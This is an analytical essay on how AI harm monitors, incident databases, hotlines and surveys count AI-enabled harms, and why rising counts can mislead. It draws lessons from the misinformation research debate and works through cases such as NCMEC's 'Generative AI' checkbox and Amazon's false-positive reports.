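# Calibrating Public Claims About AI-Enabled Harms When Monitoring Rewards Alarm

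## AI harm monitors and the precedent of misinformation research

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now play a part in harms including fraud, fake sexual images, suicides and road crashes. An AI harm monitor is any body that tracks such harms and reports on them publicly. Legislators, journalists and the public rely on this mixed group of organisations because official statistics on AI harm hardly exist. AI has little like the long-established systems for reporting accidents in aviation and side effects in medicine. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in California's law on the most advanced models are narrow, and that neither law obliges the authorities to publish what they receive.

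The most systematic monitors are incident databases, public catalogues of reported AI harms that their editors usually compile from news stories. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can submit reports to, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 associated reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports from around the world and includes hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet done any harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from three such collections, each of which defined harm, risk and incident differently.

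Other monitors use different sources. Hotlines take reports directly from victims and the public. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, for example, has analysts assess reports of child sexual abuse images and publishes counts that include AI-generated images. Campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate often have staff pose as users and send harmful requests to a chatbot, then publish the share of answers that were harmful. Security vendors, which sell protection against fraud and intrusion, publish figures on attacks against their customers, and sometimes surveys. AI companies issue threat reports, usually case studies of accounts they have banned for misuse. Academic researchers sample, survey and experiment, and they also reanalyse data from the other monitors. Hotlines learn little about people who don't contact them, and vendors learn little about firms that aren't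 their customers.

Claims published by harm monitors can spread quickly. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model" (a deepfake is synthetic video, sound or imagery that imitates a real person). Four days later, The Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, present this episode as a criticism of their own side. They took the treatment of an informal post as a "study" as a sign of how much the public wants such verdicts and how careful monitors should be in giving them.

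### Five different claims

A statement about AI harm can contain at least five different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Voice-cloning fraud is the example here.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | A fraudster used a cloned voice to rob someone | Reliable records of one case |
| It happened N times | 600 people lost money this way last year | A count, and a rule for what goes into it |
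| It happens at this rate | One adult in 10,000 loses money this way each year | A count and a denominator, the total against which to set it |
| AI caused it | Without the cloned voice, the victims would have kept their money | A comparison with what fraudsters would have done anyway |
| It will grow | More people will lose money this way next year | A trend in the rate, and a reason to expect it to continue |

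A claim in one row can be established while a claim in another remains unknown. A court may establish that a chatbot contributed to one death, for example, while nobody knows how often such deaths occur. Problems arise when evidence for one row is used as evidence for another. A catalogue of news stories is good evidence that deepfake frauds happened, and it gives a minimum count. "Industrial scale" suggests a rate. "Default business model" goes further and describes how fraudsters in general work. A collection of deepfake stories cannot establish that, because journalists seldom report the ordinary frauds needed for comparison.

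Claims about growth are especially easy to get wrong in this way. Mengesha and colleagues list three reasons a count of incidents may rise: people use AI more, each use does more harm, or journalists and victims report more of what happens. Readers can't tell these apart from a rising count alone, and only the second means that AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

### Calibration

A claim is calibrated when its stated size and confidence match the evidence. The idea comes from forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen.

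A claim can be true and still fail this test. Suppose a national fraud hotline logs 200 complaints about cloned voices in one year and 600 in the next, and its director announces that voice-clone fraud has tripled. Between the two years, the hotline advertised on television and total calls rose from 20,000 to 60,000, so complaints about cloned voices made up 1% of calls in both years. The records are compatible with a tripling of the fraud and also with no change. A later survey of bank customers finds that the fraud did triple, but the director did not have that evidence when making the claim.

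The director was right that the fraud had tripled, but spoke as if certain when the hotline's evidence justified perhaps a one-in-three chance. A monitor that makes thirty announcements on evidence of that quality should expect about twenty to be wrong. An AI company that looked at the steady 1% and announced that voice-clone fraud was not rising would have been wrong, and just as overconfident as the director.

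### How misinformation research grew

Researchers have already had a long dispute over similar claims about false and misleading information online. The word "misinformation" was used earlier in psychology. From the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and others studied how leading questions distort a witness's memory, and this work became prominent during the "Satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, a wave of allegations about ritual child abuse. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) traced the term through the academic literature. They found 118 papers with the word in their title, abstract or other catalogue data in 2011, and 3,380 in 2023.

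The surge in misinformation research began in 2016, after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, which many commentators attributed to widespread online falsehoods. Interest grew again with the pandemic, and in 2020 the head of the World Health Organization spoke of an "infodemic". By January 2024 the World Economic Forum was ranking misinformation among the greatest threats to humanity, and Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* defended that ranking against its critics. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, took up the topic in 2009 expecting to spend a few years on it, but was still studying it fifteen years later, according to Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature written for the journal Science.

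As misinformation research grew, people within the field began to criticise it. In *Mis- and disinformation studies are too big to fail*, Camargo and Simon (2022) credited the field with alerting society to real dangers and pushing journalists to hold platforms to account. They also collected the main criticisms: key terms had no settled meaning, some work assumed simple and strong media effects, and academic incentives, including funding, favoured quick, striking results. They warned that talk of an "infodemic" or a "misinformation crisis" could feed a moral panic, which governments might use as cover for restricting speech. Some governments have done so, and according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, authorities in various countries have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016.

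Political pressure also came from the other side. In the United States, a Republican-led congressional committee investigated whether misinformation researchers had colluded with companies and officials to silence conservatives, and Stanford University wound down much of its Internet Observatory, a leading research group. An overstated claim in this field could lend support to censorship, and people who wanted the research to stop could also use it to argue their case.

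### Three misperceptions

Budak, Nyhan and three colleagues thought that public alarm about online misinformation had gone beyond the evidence. Their June 2024 review in Nature, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, identified three misperceptions common among journalists, politicians and public intellectuals.

In the behavioural studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed, false and extreme content makes up a single-digit percentage or less of what people see, and a small minority of users accounts for most of the exposure. Americans, however, estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues attribute this gap to recurring habits in public debate. Writers quote totals without saying how much content a platform carries or how much else each person reads and watches. They also quote averages that a few heavy consumers have pulled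 upwards, and treat likes and shares, which are public, as a guide to what people look at in private.

Another misperception is that platform algorithms are the main driver of that exposure. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The users saw less from politically like-minded sources but more from untrustworthy ones, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Budak and colleagues conclude that demand matters more than recommendation, because people who watch extremist channels on YouTube often subscribe to them or arrive by links from other sites. The experiment's results are harder to interpret than they first seemed, because Meta, which owns both Facebook and Instagram, also adjusted its default algorithm while the study was running. Other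 scientists have since criticised Meta for not making this clear.

Budak and colleagues also dispute the belief that social media is a primary cause of wider ills such as polarisation. Much of the case for that belief rests on social media use and these problems rising together. One press report called France's gilets jaunes (yellow vests) movement "a beast born entirely from Facebook", and the protesters did organise there. But nobody knows whether the protests would have been smaller or milder without Facebook, in a country with a tradition of street protest going back to the Revolution. Experiments that take people off the platform have found small and mixed effects.

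This evidence does not show that misinformation is harmless, and Budak and colleagues do not claim that it does. They expect the harm to fall among heavy consumers, and ask platforms and researchers to measure exposure in that group rather than rely on averages. They add that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that conditions elsewhere are probably worse. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours working against false or misleading content, only 13% of them on material from outside the United States. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author, at first urged colleagues to take misinformation seriously, but more recently has pleaded with them, as Science reported, to "Stop making these unsupported claims".

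### Symptom or cause

In a 2022 post for the London School of Economics, the philosopher Daniel Williams, then at Cambridge, offered an explanation for why so many people believe false things when most see so little falsehood. He accepts that populist leaders lie and that many people are badly misinformed, but denies that gullibility is the cause. He argues that people are generally too suspicious of others' claims and that most propaganda fails. The exception is when people want to believe something, often because their group favours it. Even then they need to feel that evidence is on their side, so pundits and media firms compete to supply the justification, and audiences reward them with attention, status and money. Williams calls this a marketplace of rationalisations. A skilled supplier, like a good defence lawyer, has no need to lie, because they can select and package true facts to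 support what the audience wants to believe.

Williams argued in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas that misinformation is often a symptom of deeper problems, which debunking will not fix. The practical lesson, in an interview for Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), was that governments should establish whether misinformation causes these problems or results from them before they consider bans.

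Defenders of the field answered both the argument about exposure and the argument about causes. In *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) reject the choice between treating misinformation as a symptom and treating it as a cause, since a symptom can also have effects. Distrust of institutions may make people receptive to a false claim about vaccines, and the claim may then deepen the distrust. They compare this to a fire, which needs oxygen but is still blamed on whoever struck the match. They argue that if misinformation were merely a symptom, the world would be no different without it, which they find implausible. For example, the false belief that a childhood vaccine causes autism would hardly have spread if the media had not publicised fraudulent research.

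This refutes a strong version of the symptom thesis. It is a weaker objection to Williams, who says "often" and "for the most part" and allows that people are sometimes simply duped. The remaining disagreement is about how often that happens. The usual observation that heavy consumers of misinformation are already partisan cannot settle it, since their views may have led them to seek out the content, or earlier content may have helped to form those views.

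In the same issue of Nature as the review, a group of researchers argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Their longer follow-up in American Psychologist, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024), disputes the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important outcomes. When the hosts of Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) put the title question to Sander van der Linden, a member of the group, he answered, "Absolutely not." Yet *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, lists how much misinformation affects real-world behaviour among the significant questions that remain.

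Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) gave a different reply in *Misinformed about misinformation*. They think that whether misinformation shapes public opinion is too broad a question to answer, and that researchers should ask when, how, where and among whom it does so. Diaspora communities, for instance, may face influence operations from both their old country and their new one, which a national average would not show.

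### What counts as misinformation

Much of the disagreement over how common misinformation is depends on how it is defined, and the two sides nearly agree on this. Ecker and colleagues say that misinformation is common enough to matter "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". Pasquetto and colleagues object that the low figures in the Nature review depend on counting only false claims from unreliable sites. This objection is roughly fair, although the review covers many studies with varying methods. Most of those studies classify whole websites as untrustworthy, a shortcut that counts some accurate articles as misinformation and misses false ones on respectable sites.

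Vaccine news on Facebook shows how much the choice can change the answer. In January 2021 the Chicago Tribune reported in a headline that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story was factual and made clear that the authorities had not linked the death to the vaccine. More than 54 million people in the United States saw it on Facebook, and many of them no doubt read only the headline.

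Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied such links in a 2024 paper for Science. They estimated how much each link would lower a reader's intention to get vaccinated and weighted that effect by the number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered intentions more per view than unflagged ones, but few people saw them, partly because Facebook limited their spread. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, flagged content lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user in total, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. A researcher who counts only flagged falsehoods in these feeds will therefore find a negligible problem and miss the serious one caused by misleading content.

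The two results do not conflict, and some of the same people produced both. Allen and Watts also co-wrote a 2020 paper that put fabricated news at 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, and Watts co-wrote the Nature review. In *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* (Scientific American), Allen and Rand argue that "fake news" in the narrow sense explains only a small part of what misleads people, and that mainstream outlets and political leaders account for much more.

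A drawback of the broad definition is that somebody must decide what is misleading. In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, more than half were inclined to count clickbait headlines as misinformation. Nyhan does not want to call the Tribune story misinformation. Allen and Rand suggest that researchers could decide by testing experimentally whether an item leaves readers with less accurate beliefs. That would make the judgement less arbitrary, though someone would still have to decide which beliefs are accurate.

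The broad definition also applies to what the monitors themselves publish. If a hotline announced that complaints had tripled but didn't mention its television campaign, the announcement would be accurate but misleading, much like the Tribune's headline. Budak and colleagues call the exaggerated claims in their own area "misinformation about misinformation".

*Global Crisis or Overblown Problem?* divides the misinformation debate into disputes over prevalence, causal role and the legitimacy of the research, and concludes that there are fewer genuine disagreements than it seems. That looks right for prevalence, because most of the difference between two researchers goes away once they state what they are counting. The causal dispute is harder to resolve because it requires a comparison with a world that had less misinformation, which agreeing on definitions doesn't provide.

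### How far the analogy with AI goes

AI harm monitors share several of the difficulties of misinformation research. "AI incident" is as loose a term as "misinformation", and a series that includes hazards as well as completed harms will give a different impression from one that leaves hazards out. Companies hold most of the usage data, and chatbot conversations are even harder for outsiders to observe than public posts. There is a similar geographical skew. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large English-speaking AI companies and miss whatever journalists do not report.

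Because of that last problem, the precedent does not justify discounting alarming claims in general. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases. Incident reporting favours sudden, shocking events, while slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a moment anyone would report. The same database can therefore overstate how common one harm is and almost entirely miss another.

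The analogy with misinformation research is weaker for harms to individual victims. Budak and colleagues considered only how false and extreme content affects mass opinion, where it makes sense to ask what share of people's reading that content takes up. A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl may reach only thirty classmates and make up a negligible part of anyone's feed, but that does not reduce the harm to her. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam has lost them however rare such scams are. A low rate still matters when a government decides where to spend money, but it does not show that the victims' losses are small. Unlike a change in public opinion, frauds and faked images also leave something to count, such as a sum of money, a date or a file.

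Williams's argument about demand applies to some AI harms better than others. People who read conspiracy theories have often looked for them, but the targets of voice-clone fraud and the people shown in faked images did not seek out what harmed them. In those cases, the demand comes from the perpetrator. Self-harm is the closest case to the misinformation debate. A user in distress seeks out the conversation, often when the distress is already well advanced, and whether the chatbot made matters worse is much like the question that divides Williams from Tay and colleagues.

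Publication delays also matter more for research on AI than for research on social media. Nature received the manuscript by Budak and colleagues in October 2021 and published it in June 2024, and many of the studies it covers describe behaviour between 2016 and 2021. That delay is tolerable for a claim about how people use established social media platforms, but AI systems change within months. A low rate of harm measured on last year's models is weak evidence about this year's, which may be able to do things that the older ones could not. A high rate is equally weak evidence if the company has since fixed the fault or withdrawn the model.

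## How harms become records

Most harms that involve AI leave no public trace. The probability that a harm is recorded if it occurs, called its reporting propensity, differs so much between kinds of harm that the most recorded kinds may not be the most common. People and software also sometimes log events that did not happen or were not what they seemed.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The table starts with 1,000 hypothetical voice-cloning frauds and applies an assumed pass rate of 60% at each filter.

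| Filter | What has to happen | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The victim notices the fraud | 600 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that the voice was synthetic | 360 |
| Recording | A bank or the police write this down and keep it | 216 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it, usually a journalist | 130 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 78 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident | 47 |

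Fewer than 5% of the frauds get through all the filters, although no single filter looks severe. The 60% is invented, but the multiplication matters whatever the real values are. A kind of harm that passes each filter 90% of the time would leave 531 records per 1,000 cases, so it would look eleven times as common as voice-cloning fraud even if the two were equally common. Small changes in the pass rate also compound. If it rose from 60% to 66% at every filter, the number of records would grow by 77% with no increase in fraud.

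Harms are easily recorded when they are sudden, novel and obviously caused by AI, and when they happen to English speakers who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and draws a statement from the company. Another is a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that victims take to court have a moderate chance of being recorded. The least likely to be recorded are harms like those of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

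Harms at work are also hard to find. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the two main databases in August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no direct filter for workers, so Ledford searched by keyword, read the results, and found 57 labour-related incidents out of 721. The OECD's monitor did tag workers as affected parties, but those incidents clustered in arts and entertainment, at a time when the Hollywood strikes were drawing heavy coverage. A policymaker who relied on the tags might conclude that AI threatens actors more than warehouse staff, when the difference could come entirely from press coverage.

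### How the two main databases collect entries

By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit stories they come across in their ordinary reading, though some run keyword alerts. Because so few people send most of the submissions, the annual total probably depends to some extent on how much time they have.

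Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and general criticism of a product don't qualify. The editors don't investigate the facts themselves, so an entry records a public allegation, which may later turn out to be wrong.

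The editors also try to keep one event to one entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry months later, they add the inquiry to the existing entry as a further report. But some harms don't divide neatly into events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's role began, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably create one entry for the whole scandal or one for every family. For disinformation campaigns, the current rules allow both an entry for the campaign and another for a notable episode within it.

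Entries therefore vary widely in how many instances they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. Their software estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries about broad patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Six of the other ten entries were about individual people.

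The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". Language models read the summaries of events that mention AI and sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, then check the individual articles, settling any disagreement by majority. Another model compares each new event with the most similar ones already in the monitor and merges those that seem to be the same.

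The monitor can count one case several times because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to count as a separate event. Journalists often return to a case over months or years to cover a lawsuit, write a long feature or report a verdict, and each return can create a new entry. The monitor also picks up composite stories, which discuss a trend or a danger and mention several cases.

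Mengesha and colleagues ran their self-harm search on the American cases in the OECD's monitor and got 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw matches suggest that the problem grew almost tenfold in a year, but the four remaining cases are too few to support any trend.

They argue that even an inflated database probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, because so much goes unreported. That may be true of totals, but it doesn't make trends or comparisons reliable. The inflation grows with press interest, so a harm that journalists cover repeatedly will seem to be spreading faster than one they mention once.

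The number of recorded incidents also depends heavily on the database. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

### From 233 incidents to 362

The most quoted figure from these databases appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly overview of AI. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

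This is good evidence that the public record grew, because editors found published support for 362 separate events and judged that AI had played a part in each. It is much weaker evidence that AI did 55% more harm. In the imaginary funnel, the same rise would follow if the number of harms stayed the same and the pass rate at each filter went from 60% to just under 65%. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, says that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny and that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction" of the harm people experience.

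The totals also keep changing after the year ends. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that editors continue to add cases to past years. Two people who download the data a few months apart may calculate different growth rates.

The total also combines opposite trends. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents of malicious use, mostly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. These breakdowns come from an MIT tracker that uses a language model to classify the database's entries. Its severity ratings need particular caution. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated 10 incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and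 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a very small test, but if experts differ this much over the same articles, a modest rise in "severe" incidents could easily come from how incidents were rated.

Stanford HAI notes that the OECD's monitor also shows a sharp increase, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. This adds only limited support, because the two databases probably draw on much of the same news coverage. January was also the month of the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and a four-day window tends to split weeks of follow-up articles about one scandal into several events. The OECD's own study of the monitor, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, is more careful. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. However, a theme's share can fall while the harm grows, if journalists' interest in something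 else grows faster.

Comparing companies by incident counts is just as risky. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports implicate Meta but leave out which tool the scammers used. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator, and add that a lack of records does not mean a lack of incidents.

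### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Hotlines avoid some of these filters because reports reach them directly. US law requires online platforms to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress established, runs this hotline and passes what it can to the police.

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, a tick means that somebody believes the file contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, written requests for such images, and existing abuse photographs that users had uploaded to AI tools or that companies had found in data they were collecting to train models.

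NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it received 485,000, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. The New York Times published the new figure in July 2025 under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated at an alarming rate. NCMEC used more careful wording in a blog post that autumn, but still wrote of an "alarming increase" and did not explain that a tick in the report form's AI box could mean several things.

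In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had scanned data from outside sources, including the public web, for child sexual abuse material before using it to train AI models. The Star also ran the article, as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. Amazon's software turned each file into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images of real children. Amazon removed and reported any matches. A spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

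The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn had interviewed NCMEC and several companies about the form a year earlier, and had wondered since July what Amazon's number meant. On the day of the Bloomberg article, she pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports behind the supposed surge had involved no AI-generated images. She blamed Amazon for sending so many reports with so little information. But NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox inconsistently, so she asked it to replace the box with more specific options and to correct the public misunderstanding. For six months, legislators and regulators had had a badly wrong idea of how much AI-generated material companies were reporting. She also wondered why NCMEC had not obtained an explanation from Amazon when reports from the company's AI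 division rose from about 84 a day to more than 2,000.

NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year rebuild of its reporting systems that would allow more detailed reports. It added that companies decide what to disclose, so no form can make up for what they leave out. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. "They choose not to give detail," NCMEC wrote. Amazon told Bloomberg that, because of how it sourced the data, it did not have the information investigators would need. It had set its scanner to flag too much so that it would miss nothing, and it accepted that this produced many false positives. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

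Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the more than 1.5 million AI-related reports for all of 2025.

| What the reports concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering CSAM with AI tools, without written prompts | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images and written prompts | 30,000 |
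| CSAM in AI training data, excluding Amazon's reports | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The category closest to what the headlines described, users generating or possessing AI-generated material, accounts for 7,000 reports, less than half a percent of the total. But 7,000 would be a poor replacement for the original figure, because some of the 145,000 reports about altered files may well involve new abusive images, some of the 30,000 attempts may have succeeded, and the 133,000 undetermined reports could be almost anything. On this breakdown, the number of reports that involve AI-made or AI-altered material could be anywhere from 7,000 to about 315,000. The listed groups other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000 rather than 400,000, so about 70,000 more reports do not appear in any category.

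Pfefferkorn had concluded in January, from an NCMEC official's remark to Bloomberg, that reports of AI-generated material were very low in volume, which she called "really good news". The official had said that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". That seems inconsistent with the roughly 400,000 reports from other sources that NCMEC disclosed in March, unless the official was thinking only of training data, so the correction may have gone too far.

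In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April, Amazon (2026) stated that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from its AI division in 2025 and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. Over nine months, the public had heard that reports of this kind showed a flood of AI-generated abuse images, then that they were old photographs of real abuse, and finally that nearly all of them showed no abuse. The reports contained too little information for anyone outside Amazon to tell which account was correct.

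Even without Amazon's reports, the remaining 400,000 are about six times the total for 2024. More offenders may be using AI, or more companies may be scanning for such material and ticking the box. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking children directly

If a boy uses a "nudify" app on a classmate's photograph and passes the result around on his friends' phones, the image may never come to the attention of a company or a hotline. Surveys can pick up such unreported cases because researchers ask possible victims directly.

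UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), a statement from 4 February, gives the first results of one such project, carried out with ECPAT, a network of groups against the sexual exploitation of children, and the police organisation INTERPOL. In each of 11 countries, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos ran a nationally representative household survey of one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer per household. The samples were designed to cover between 91% and 100% of the national population. From these surveys, UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, as many as one child in 25 was affected.

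This is better evidence of how common the abuse is than hotline reports, however many, because the researchers chose whom to ask. UNICEF writes that 1.2 million children "disclosed" the abuse, but the researchers interviewed a sample and scaled the answers up to the population. The statement gives no sample sizes or margins of error, which matter a great deal when few children answer yes. In a survey of 1,000 children, one in 25 is 40 children, and if ten of them had misunderstood the question, removing their answers would lower the estimate by a quarter. A child may also be wrong about whether AI was involved, since people could make fake nude pictures long before AI.

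Other errors push the estimate down. Children cannot report an image they have never learned about, and some will not admit to knowing of one in an interview at home. UNICEF's "at least" is reasonable if these omissions outweigh the mistaken reports, though its statement does not show that they do. The figure of one in 25 describes the worst-affected countries rather than the average. UNICEF also presents the results as confirming a "fast-growing threat", but a single survey cannot show growth because it covers only one period. UNICEF is publishing more detailed national reports during 2026.

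The survey and the hotline count different things in different places, so the difference between their figures is not meaningful. But together they show why an overstated record is no reason to think a harm is rare. The ticked boxes led the public to greatly overestimate how many AI-generated images companies were reporting. In the same year, hundreds of thousands of children may have been victims of sexual deepfakes that never reached a hotline or a newspaper. The incident databases also fall far short of the survey's figure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes only 1,331 incidents, across every kind of AI harm to children. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend surveys for harms as widespread as sexual deepfakes.

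### When a law changes the count

A new law can change reporting far faster than behaviour changes. In 2023, online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking. Congress passed the REPORT Act in 2024, expanding what platforms have to report, and in 2025 they sent 105,877 reports, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the Act and regards the new figure as a more realistic picture of how many children are being trafficked online.

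The change gives a rare indication of how many cases a single filter can keep out of the records. If the amount of trafficking that platforms could have reported was the same in 2023 and 2025, and the reports were equally sound in both years, then platforms passed on only about 8% as much in 2023 as in 2025. The second assumption is doubtful. Companies sometimes report far too much, as Amazon did with its million false positives, and some of the new trafficking reports may be mistaken. According to NCMEC's post, reports of online enticement also rose 156% between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million, but the post doesn't estimate how much of that rise the expanded reporting rules explain.

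Reporting duties for AI are likely to cause similar jumps. New York's RAISE Act will require some of the largest AI developers to report serious incidents from 2027. If the authorities publish totals, those from the first years will mostly reflect companies learning what they have to report. A rise during that period will be weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous, and measuring a trend will require starting a new series on the date the law takes effect.

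## From counts to rates

A count of incidents can rise through more use, more harm per use or more reporting. One equation combines the three:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles that driverless cars cover. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure.

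Because the three terms multiply, a count can rise steeply while a technology becomes safer to use. The table gives invented figures for one chatbot.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harm rate (per million conversations) | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Reporting propensity | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
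| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents triple, although each conversation is half as likely to do harm. They would also have tripled if exposure and reporting had stayed constant and the chatbot had become three times as dangerous. But the chatbot harms twice as many people in the second year, so a company that announced only the halved rate would leave out the increase that matters most to the doctors who treat them.

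Dividing the count by exposure corrects for changes in exposure, but the result is still the harm rate multiplied by the reporting propensity. In this example, recorded incidents fall by 25%, from 10 to 7.5 per million conversations, while the true rate falls by 50%. If journalists had taken more interest and reporting had risen to 25%, the recorded rate would have risen to 12.5 per million even though the true rate halved.

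### What to divide by

For most AI harms, nobody knows the exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driverless cars are the main exception, because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations where a deepfake could do damage, and no registry covers any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many decisions AI shapes.

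Analysts sometimes fall back on whatever they can count. In their study of deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars that users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark that indicates interest in a tool, but someone who stars a tool may use it thousands of times or never.

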